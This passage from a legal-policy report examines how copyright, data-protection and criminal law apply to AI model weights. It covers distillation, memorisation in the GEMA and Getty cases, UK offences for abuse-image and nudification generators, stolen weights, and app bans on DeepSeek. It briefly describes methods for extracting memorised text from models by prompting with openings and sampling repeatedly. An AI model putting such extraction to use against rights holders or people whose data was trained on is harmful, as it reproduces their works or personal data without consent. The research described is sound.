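The developer's purpose separates these cases better. A statute could define a distilled model as one whose developer knowingly gathered a particular model's answers or grades and trained on them to reproduce its abilities. Google's licence for Gemma already uses a similar test. This definition would cover SenseTime's purchased transcripts but not the stray answers in DeepSeek's web pages, and a minimum cost like New York's would exclude the student. However, it would be hard to prove that a model met the definition. The teacher's logs show which answers went out, but only the developer's records show what it trained on and why, and those records may be in Hangzhou or Beijing.

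A law could also leave the student model undefined and punish the way its developer got the teacher's answers. Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack takes a similar approach, since it covers covert, large-scale campaigns that lack the original developer's permission. Investigators could prove much of the case from the teacher's logs and payment records. Such a law would apply to Moonshot if it used false accounts to train Kimi K3, but not to people who downloaded K3 and run it on their own computers.

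## Whether a model counts as a copy of its training data

A language model may contain some of the text it was trained on. If its weights count as a copy of a novel, a song or a personal record, anyone who stores the weights has a copy of that work or record, and anyone who posts them distributes it. Copyright or data protection law would then already cover a 4-bit Llama model on a student's laptop, even if no AI statute mentions the model.

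### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually say that a model has memorised a passage if it can continue the passage word for word from its opening. They can measure this without running the model thousands of times. They give the model the opening, look up the probability it assigns to each correct next token, and multiply the probabilities. For a continuation of 50 tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

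If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 percent, it will reproduce the passage exactly in about one attempt in 200. To reproduce it half the time, the model must average 98.6 percent per token. At 50 percent per token, which is already good guessing, the chance is about one in 10^15. A long exact continuation is therefore strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

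*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In the first version of the study, this model had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, counting passages that it would continue correctly at least half the time. The largest of the LLaMA models that leaked in 2023, which is nearly the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised 4.4 percent. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

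The 42 percent figure understates how much of the book someone can extract. A continuation with a probability of 10 percent may still be far more likely than any other, and software that searches for the most likely text will then find it. Cooper and colleagues recovered almost the whole novel from Llama 3.1 70B by starting with its first few words.

Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between books, since people quote famous novels on many web pages. It may also explain the difference between the two Meta models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the first LLaMA, so the same passages probably appeared more often in its training data.

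The common objection that models are too small to store their training data does not rule out a copy of any particular work. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* cites an estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold 31.5 GB, a tiny fraction of the roughly 60,000 GB that 15 trillion tokens of text take up. But 31.5 GB is enough for about 70,000 novels the length of the first Harry Potter book.

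### The Munich cases

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers used very simple prompts to ask GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lyrics of each song, with web search turned off, and got recognisable versions of all nine. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data. The judges found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

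OpenAI argued that users can provoke a chatbot into producing almost any text. As an example, it wrote a riddle of 13 questions, including "what is six times six?", whose combined answers contained lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example supported GEMA, because GEMA had used short questions with far less steering.

LG München I then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are a reproduction in law. EU copyright law covers reproduction in any form, and German courts ask whether a physical record lets people perceive the work, if necessary with a machine. The court held that the model's parameters were such a record, even though they express the lyrics only as probabilities. It compared them to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a kind of JPEG that scatters a picture's information through the file. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held a song.

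The MP3 comparison suggests that a quantized model is also a copy if it can still output the lyrics. Filtering the chatbot's answers would not stop the model from counting as a copy, because the court said a reproduction can exist even if perceiving it requires full access to the parameters.

OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The judges accepted that the exception can cover preparing training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, since those copies serve no further analysis.

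Wyczik objects that being able to reproduce a text is different from storing it, and that the ruling undermines the exception. The distinction is hard to defend when a model reproduces a text on request, since an MP3 file stores a song even though software must turn its numbers back into sound. The distinction is more persuasive when the model outputs the text only occasionally.

GEMA's second case raised that problem. GEMA sued Suno, an American company whose model generates music, over six songs. GEMA's staff entered each song's lyrics, title and style, and Suno returned recognisable versions of the music. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", they submitted the same prompt 176 times and put only one result in evidence. In its judgment of 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) said that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but repetition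 makes a rare result easier to find. A song with a 1 percent chance of appearing on each attempt has an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts. The judges' better point was that a match this close is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the song.

Suno also argued that its model was too small to store its training data. The court found this irrelevant, since GEMA had claimed only that six songs were in the model.

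LG München I prohibited Suno from storing the songs as parameters in Germany and from communicating them to the public by offering a model there that contains them. A hosting company had placed copies of the model on servers near its users, including servers in Germany. After the hearing, Suno said it no longer kept any weights there. The court refused to consider this statement because it came too late, and added that Suno would in any case have had to give a formal undertaking backed by a penalty. Suno can comply with the first prohibition, but not the second, by keeping its weights abroad.

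OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the dispute first, in case C-250/25. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), that case raises the same questions, and German courts would have to follow the Court's answer.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

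A week before the OpenAI ruling, an English High Court judge seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a photo agency, had sued Stability over its image model, Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. The remaining copyright claim concerned secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies, even if someone else made them.

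Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that it is an infringement to import, possess or deal in an "article" that you know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Parliament had in mind physical goods such as pirated books and records, but Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article can be intangible. A file of weights can therefore be an article, even if it arrives over the internet.

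Getty lost on the second term. It argued that copying during training was enough, even if the weights contained no copy. The judge disagreed. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, she reasoned that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

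The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. GEMA proved that particular lyrics were in particular models, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on any photograph remaining in the weights. A British publisher might satisfy the English judge's test with measurements like those for Llama 3.1 70B and Harry Potter. Even Stable Diffusion has memorised a few pictures. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of its most frequently repeated training images, generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, and recovered 94 near-identical copies.

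The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) quotes her as saying the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software in general. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

If Getty's broad argument succeeds, a claimant would not have to show that a model had memorised anything. Weights would be an infringing copy if training them in the UK would have infringed copyright, which could cover most large models. Private users would be fairly safe, because the import rule exempts private and domestic use and the possession rule applies to businesses. A British start-up running Llama would be much more exposed, because after such a ruling it could hardly deny having reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy.

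A victory for Getty might not affect hosted models at all. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings weights into the UK, while the weights of the web version stay on foreign servers. A ruling for Getty could therefore make it unlawful for British businesses to download an open-weight model but still let them use the same model through a website.

### American rulings

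The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. This is close to the German test, but American judges have applied it to models inconsistently. In 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's LLaMA models as adaptations of the books they were trained on. A year later, Judge William Orrick of the same California court let a group of artists argue that Stable Diffusion contains their works in mathematical form.

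In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted Anthropic's fair use defence of its training. He assumed, without deciding, that its models had retained compressed copies of the books. The authors suing Anthropic did not claim that Claude gave users infringing text. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, after finding that nobody had got a Llama model to produce more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book.

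These rulings concern developers, and a person who downloads a model would need a separate defence. The US Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that weights can infringe if they retain substantial protected expression. In that case, people who copy the weights might infringe too, even if they did not help train the model. No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a model is a copy of its training data.

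### Personal data

Whether weights contain information about identifiable people also matters under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because storing that information counts as processing it. If weights contain such information, any company or university that keeps them needs a legal basis for doing so, and people can ask the organization to show, correct or delete their data. Purely personal use is exempt.

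Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. A model splits a name into fragments and learns statistical relations between them. The authority thought these fragments and relations lack the link to a particular person that courts have found in identifiers such as IP addresses. It concluded that people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the weights. On this view, a company can lawfully use a model even if the developer broke the law in training it.

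The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected such a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024 that December and said that authorities must assess each model individually. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the weights, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. That standard is harder to meet for published weights, because strangers can test them for as long as they like without the developer noticing.

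The Board's approach fits the evidence better. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 that seemed likely to be memorized, and found that 604 came word for word from its training data. Some included real people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. The Munich cases also count against the argument about fragments, since a model splits song lyrics into fragments too. But a telephone number in a chatbot's output is weaker evidence than lyrics that the weights contain the original, because a chatbot can easily invent a plausible number.

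In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. If the same reasoning applies to weights, a developer that still has the training data might hold personal data, while a shop that runs the same model for customer service might not. The shop would become more likely to hold personal data as extraction tools became easier to use.

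Opinion 28/2024 also says that a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, if the model contains personal data. But if a developer makes a model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, even if the training was unlawful.

### Orders to delete a model

The European Data Protection Board says that authorities may order a developer that has trained a model unlawfully to delete the data concerned. If that is not possible, they may order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

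The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained orders to delete models without having to prove that a model contained anyone's data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information, and confirm this in a sworn statement within 90 days. A 2022 order made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models it had built with data collected unlawfully from children. Under a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete face recognition models developed from its customers' images.

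The FTC's deletion orders depend on how a company made its model, so the FTC does not need to measure memorisation. The company must delete the model even if the unlawful data was a tiny part of the training set and left no trace in the model. All three companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether deletion was justified. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training would probably contest such an order.

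Copyright owners have mostly obtained less. GEMA won an order that OpenAI stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused a six-month grace period because OpenAI had known of the complaint for a year and could have bought a licence. But the order does not require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI might comply by moving the files out of the country. German law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies unless that would be disproportionate.

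American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models. In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but not its models.

None of these orders would remove a published model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. If a court ordered Meta to withdraw Llama 3.1, Meta could take down its own uploads and train a replacement without the infringing passages, but existing copies would still contain those passages.

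Copyright owners could at least ask download sites to remove the files. They might have a stronger claim than Meta did after the LLaMA leak, since a novelist clearly owns the copyright in a novel. The novelist would have to show that the book is in the weights, and might need to show this again for each quantized or fine-tuned version. That may be feasible for Harry Potter and Llama 3.1 70B. For a book like *Sandman Slim*, with a score of 0.13 percent, the file may contain too little of the text to support a claim.

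## Crimes of possessing or supplying a model

Under a few criminal laws, a person can go to prison for having a model or passing one on, whereas a company that loses a copyright or data protection case usually has to pay money or delete something. The most explicit of these criminal laws is the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, passed on 29 April, which created separate offences for two kinds of image generator. It criminalises mere possession of generators of child sexual abuse (CSA) images, but not of "nudification" tools.

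### Generators of child sexual abuse images

British law already prohibited making, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI, but not the models that produce them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

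Section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating CSA images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The definition of "thing" includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it covers model weights without naming them. The word "facilitating" extends the offences to adapters, which can't produce an image without a base model.

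Whether something meets the definition depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted it. The definition sets no minimum file size or training compute and does not refer to any original model, so compressing or renaming a banned generator makes no legal difference.

The holder doesn't need to share that purpose. Someone who keeps a banned generator out of curiosity still commits the offence. Parliament included defences for innocent holders, as it had for images. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that they had a banned generator. They also have one if they prove that someone sent it to them unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Ignorance is also a defence to supplying a generator, but not to making one.

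The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Company directors who consent to the offence or connive at it are also liable. The offence also covers what British people and companies do abroad.

The definition includes services, but a subscriber to a website that generates abuse images controls only an account, so probably only the operator "possesses" the generator. The subscriber could still be charged with making any images the site produced at their request.

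In late August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked section 72 as not in force. Until ministers bring it into force, prosecutors have to rely on the older laws about images.

### Nudification tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". These are broadly realistic fakes that appear to show a person naked or in a sexual act. The maximum sentence is three years.

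Someone who only keeps a nudification model on a laptop doesn't break section 99. Ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban targets people who design, supply and profit from these tools, not the individuals who use them. The House of Lords added a separate possession offence, but a minister rejected it in the Commons on 14 April (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

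Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the thing for use as such a generator. They don't have to prove what the supplier was thinking. An app's name, advertisements and sample pictures would all be evidence, and a ban on misuse in the terms of service would do little to outweigh them.

The ministers' letter says the offence covers tools regardless of whether people use them with the consent of the person shown. A supplier has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A company that hosts a model can check uploaded photographs and block requests. A developer that publishes weights would have to rely on steps it took before publication, such as removing nude pictures from the training data. Courts have yet to decide whether such measures would be enough.

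### Four holders

The table applies both offences to four people or organisations, assuming that section 72 is in force.

| Holder | CSA image generators | Intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a general image model | No offence, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose | No offence |
| Someone with an adapter made for the banned purpose | Offence, unless they can prove a defence | No offence unless they made, altered, supplied or offered it |
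| A site that stores thousands of users' files | No offence if it does not know about the generator and removes it promptly on finding out | The same |
| A researcher who holds a banned generator to test safeguards | Offence, unless they can prove a crime-prevention purpose or have official permission | No offence for holding it, but they may need a defence if they adapt or share it |

The first holder does not commit the CSA offence even if the model can produce illegal images. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. This would hold even if the training data included some abuse images. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of links to pictures that Stability had drawn on to train Stable Diffusion. Those images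 may have made the model more dangerous, but Stability did not make the model to produce abuse images.

An adapter is an easy case only when its purpose is obvious. Suppose someone trains one on holiday photographs of a child so that a model can draw that child's face. A parent might do this to illustrate a bedtime story, or an offender to make abuse images. The two files could be almost identical, so prosecutors would need other evidence of intent, such as messages, prompts or generated pictures.

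An offender could also keep that adapter alongside another that someone had trained on adult pornography, and each might be legal by itself. Prosecutors could argue that loading both into one image program adapts the program for a banned use, but their case would be much easier to prove if the offender had saved the combination or used it.

A hosting site does not have to search its files to rely on the exemption. The exemption covers storing what users upload, but a site that also runs their adapters for paying customers is doing more than storing them. Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who run or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. It was not in force at Royal Assent either.

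A site that receives a complaint may find it hard to check the file, because the surest way to find out what an image model produces is to run it, and that could create an illegal image. Researchers have the same problem. They can argue that they acted to prevent or detect crime, but they would have to prove it after being charged. The new offences have no general defence of "legitimate reason", although Parliament provided one for possessing written abuse manuals.

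The government dealt with this by adding a power to authorise testers. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the Lords in November 2025 that the Secretary of State would approve people "subject to rigorous conditions". The power helps an AI company or charity that plans its tests and applies in advance, but it is of little use to an independent researcher who finds a suspicious adapter and wants to know what it does.

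### The chatbot amendment

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it a crime to supply certain chatbots, according to LBC's de Wolfe. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the amendments. For adult users, the offence covered content that promoted terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered pornography, encouragement of suicide or eating disorders, and other content harmful to children. Suppliers also had to assess these risks before making a chatbot available. The maximum sentence was five years.

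The test depended on what a chatbot produced, regardless of why someone had made it. Almost any general chatbot will occasionally produce something on such a list, so a developer's liability would have depended heavily on how good its risk assessment was. Someone who published weights would have had even less control over the result.

*UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the Commons rejected the proposal on 14 April. The government argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law, and easier to apply to foreign companies. It also pointed out that the amendments did not cover image generators or chatbot toys.

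Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the amendments, asked the Lords two days later to insist on them. She complained that ministers had met her concerns with "process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament. The government offered a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services through later regulations, along with a progress report by the end of 2026.

Accounts of the final Act differ. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* says the Act created a chatbot offence. But MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) says only that chatbots "are set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content, and Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expects the government to act through secondary legislation. The last two accounts fit the Commons vote better, so the final Act probably does not include the offence.

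### The EU's ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited nudification systems and systems for making child sexual abuse material. Companies may not place such a system on the market or use it, but the ban does not cover possession. Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, and each country's criminal law determines any prison sentences.

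The AI Act's general definitions also make the ban narrower than the British offences. A hobbyist who gives away a nudification adapter has probably not placed an AI system on the market, because the adapter is only part of a model and the hobbyist has no business purpose, but under the British offences the same person has supplied a "thing". The Act also exempts people from the duties of deployers when they use a system for purely personal purposes, so the case of a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate falls mainly under national law.

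The EU ban is better suited to apps and websites, which are run by companies and have customers who can describe what they bought. Regulators can order a company to withdraw its app without finding out who has copies of the underlying weights. But they would need help from criminal investigators to deal with people who exchange adapters privately.

### Stolen weights

American prosecutors can charge someone with possessing a stolen model, although the criminal law does not define a class of forbidden models. Section 1832(a)(3) of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, makes it a crime to receive, buy or possess a trade secret "knowing the same to have been stolen" or obtained without authorisation. The maximum sentence is ten years.

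The prosecution must also prove that the holder intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and either intended to injure the owner or knew that this use would do so. A start-up that buys a rival's stolen weights to sell a competing service would meet these requirements. A hobbyist who downloads leaked weights to see how they work may know they were stolen, but probably doesn't intend anyone to benefit economically. If the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government, section 1831 doesn't require an economic benefit and raises the maximum sentence to 15 years.

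Unpublished weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, since the definition covers technical information, including programs and codes, however it is stored. The law protects the information rather than a particular file, so a 4-bit copy of stolen weights would probably count too.

Congress also made it easier to prosecute the theft of models that a company uses only internally. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken Goldman Sachs's trading software, because the bank never intended to sell it. Congress amended the Act that year, so a stolen trade secret now only has to relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in commerce.

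A leak can end this protection. William Genovese offered to sell Windows source code in 2004, after other people had leaked it online. He argued that it was no longer a secret. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charge, reasoning that an illicit release does not destroy a trade secret until the information becomes generally known. Genovese had told visitors to his website that the code was hard to find. He later pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence.

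The DVD industry was less successful against Andrew Bunner, who had posted the same program that Corley's magazine had. In 2004 a California appeals court found that the information in the program was probably no longer secret, because the program had spread so widely by the time the industry sued.

Someone who bought the LLaMA weights privately on the evening they leaked might have faced a case like Genovese's. Anyone charged with holding them a month later could have relied on Bunner's case, because the weights were no longer secret. Later publicity would not excuse the original thief, but the law offers less protection against copies as more people obtain them. It offers more when a thief sells the weights privately to one buyer, because the model stays secret.

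The best-known prosecution over AI secrets concerned chips and the systems that connect them, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023. They described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the network cards that connect them. Ding copied the information into a notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he founded an AI company in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

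The evidence of his purpose came largely from his business plans and an application to a Chinese talent programme. Prosecutors in a case about weights would need similar evidence. The theft might be easier to detect, since a large model's weights take up far more storage than engineering notes. It would be harder to prove what a later buyer knew if the seller had renamed the model and invented a history for it.

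### Cached and deleted copies

Web browsers automatically store copies of images in a folder called a cache. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), an English court held that a man did not possess images in his browser's cache, because the prosecution had not shown that he knew about the cache. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, likewise refused to count thousands of cached images against a man who did not know about them and could not control them. The same year, in *United States v. Romm*, it upheld the conviction of a man who knew that his browser saved the images and could enlarge or copy them.

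Software for AI models also uses caches. When a programmer first loads a model, Hugging Face's library saves the weights in a hidden folder and reads them from there next time. A programmer who notices that the second run needs no download is in much the same position as Romm. A student who runs someone else's script on a shared computer, or someone whose device came with a model installed, may be closer to Atkins.

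The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Flyer* (2011) resembles *Porter* on deleted files. The court reversed Flyer's conviction for possessing images in parts of his disk that his computer had marked as free, because the government had no evidence that he could recover them or even knew they were there. An ordinary user who deletes a model and empties the recycle bin would therefore usually stop possessing it. A 40 GB file is also harder to recover complete than a photograph, because new files are more likely to overwrite part of it. The user could still be guilty of having possessed the model earlier.

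The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), guidance on new offences concerning pornographic images, says that possession generally means "custody or control" and can include files in a personal cloud account. It treats possession as a continuing act, and on 16 October it told people to permanently delete any newly banned images before 6 November. If officials applied the same approach to models, people would have to find and delete their cloud copies as well as the file on their laptop. Three weeks might be enough for a person with a few pictures, but a university with years of backups would probably need longer.

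Legislators have sometimes avoided disputes about whether cached files count as possession by punishing access instead. In 2012 New York's highest court held that merely viewing illegal images online was not possession, and the state then made it a crime to knowingly access them with intent to view them. Federal law already had a similar provision. A legislature could also criminalize access to a banned hosted model, and prosecutors would then rely on the provider's logs instead of the user's disk.

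### The law on hacking tools

British legislators had to deal with hacking tools that also have legitimate uses long before they considered image generators. A password-guessing program, for example, can help a hacker or a company checking its own security. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force since 2008, covers any "article", including programs and data in electronic form, so it already applies to model weights.

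The section creates several offences, each with a maximum of two years in prison. A person may not make, adapt, supply or offer an article intending that someone use it for hacking, or supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. Simply having an article such as a password cracker is legal, and obtaining one is an offence only if the person intends to use it for hacking or wants it supplied for that use.

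The word "likely" worried security professionals, because anyone who publishes a popular testing tool can expect some criminals to use it. The Crown Prosecution Service responded with guidance telling prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether legitimate businesses sell it, how widely people use it lawfully, and how the criminal use compares with the original purpose. This protects most security researchers in practice, but they depend on prosecutors' judgment, and the statute lists no exempt uses.

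The same doubt applies to a developer who publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. With millions of downloads, some criminal use is almost certain, but any particular copy is unlikely to be used for crime. The guidance would favour the developer of a general model, but not the seller of a model fine-tuned to write ransomware and advertised on a criminal forum.

As a teenager, Adam Mudd wrote a program called Titanium Stresser and charged customers to use it to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. Customers used it for about 1.7 million attacks. Companies legitimately "stress test" their own websites to check how much traffic they can take, but calling the program a stresser did not prevent Mudd's conviction. He pleaded guilty to offences that included supplying an article for hacking, and in 2017 a court sent him to prison.

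### When a purpose test can be enforced

Sellers like Mudd are the easiest targets for a purpose-based law because they have to tell customers what the product does. An undercover officer can buy a nudification model, save the advertisement and trace the payment. Section 99 applies only to makers and suppliers, and its reasonable-person test lets a court rely on this evidence without a confession. The law has a good chance of working against commercial services that British authorities can reach, but a seller abroad who uses a false name remains difficult to arrest.

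Possession is harder to discover. Border officers can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds, but according to the government's factsheet, the scan finds only files already in a police database. It would therefore miss a new adapter. Police will probably find most generators while searching a suspect's devices for images. If they find images too, a possession charge for the generator adds little. The new offence matters more when a person has deleted the images but kept the generator, or trades in models without keeping images.

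The British wording is also harder to evade than the "solely and exclusively" test for American machine-gun parts. Section 72 has no such words, so adding harmless pictures to an adapter's training set would not make the adapter legal if its maker still intended it for abuse images. But the law is less certain for people whose files have several uses. Courts will have to decide how prominent the banned purpose must be, and the defences put much of the risk of a mistake on the accused.

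A ban on possessing models made for crime works poorly for general-purpose models, however dangerous they are. Anthropic built Mythos to do many kinds of work, and the organisations with access to it mostly use it to protect their systems. A person who stole its weights would not be holding something made for crime, even if they planned to use them to attack a hospital. Prosecutors could charge the person with theft, or under section 3A if they could prove the plan. To ban possession of the model itself, a legislature would have to identify it by something other than its purpose, such as its name, abilities or training compute.

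## Apps and devices with a model inside

The criminal laws in the last section apply to whoever holds or supplies the file. Other laws regulate a product, such as an app, a phone or a car, but not the weights inside it. A product has a name and a seller, so a regulator can order a shop to stop selling it even if the regulator can't identify the model inside.

### Models and systems in the AI Act

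The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. A model becomes a system only when combined with other components, such as a user interface, according to the Act's preamble, and Sun and colleagues' definitions are similar. A folder of weights on Hugging Face is therefore a model, while a chatbot app that uses those weights is a system.

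A company that offers an app built on its own general-purpose model also places the model on the market. The same can apply when another company makes the product. If an American developer supplies a model to a Korean phone maker that sells phones containing it in Germany, the developer has placed its model on the EU market under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The developer can avoid this if its terms clearly exclude use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. If the phone maker sells the phones in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as of the AI system.

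Otherwise the two companies divide the duties. The developer documents the model and gives the phone maker the information needed to build on it. The phone maker, as provider of the system, must make sure the phone's assistant tells people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A German shop that sells the phone is a distributor. An employer that used the assistant to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use and the phone maker did not intend the assistant for it.

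Meta's terms for Llama 4 treat the weights differently from products with the weights inside. Meta does not license the family's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the EU. But it exempts end users of products that contain these models. A French company therefore has no licence to download the weights, but its staff may use an American product that contains them. Because of this exemption, Meta has probably not excluded the EU as completely as the Commission requires.

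### The restrictions on DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and offered R1 free through its app and website, which sent users' prompts to China. By the end of the month, Microsoft and Amazon were running R1 on their own clouds, which sent nothing to DeepSeek. Microsoft treated the app and the weights differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May that employees were not allowed to use the DeepSeek app, while customers could use R1 on Microsoft's servers.

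The table shows what each restriction names, and whether it covers R1 when an American or European company hosts it.

| Restriction | Object named | Same weights on a Western host? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025 | The app, on government devices | Not on an ordinary reading |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek "products, applications and web services", on government systems | Arguably, if weights are a "product" |
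| Italy, January 2025 | Two companies' processing of Italian users' data | No |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | No |
| Berlin's request to Apple and Google, June 2025 | The service and its apps | No |
| US defence law for 2026 | AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, and successors | Yes, in defence systems and contract work |
| China FIREWALL Act (bill) | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them | Yes, for federal agencies |

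The three privacy regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data. The companies behind DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's privacy commission persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads while it corrected its practices. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed after about ten weeks.

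The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) found that DeepSeek was sending personal data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. In May, she asked the company to comply with the law or remove its apps from German stores. When it did neither, she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to review the reports and decide whether to remove the apps. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises the concern that such notices could make app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app might be treated as illegal in one EU country but acceptable in another.

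None of these regulators needed to restrict the weights, because a model running on a German company's own server sends no data to Hangzhou. An app ban does little for a government worried about censorship or hidden flaws in the model itself, since these stay in the weights wherever someone runs them. The device bans in Texas, New York and Virginia protect official data from the app, but a state agency could still buy a service that runs R1 in Ohio.

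### Federal procurement

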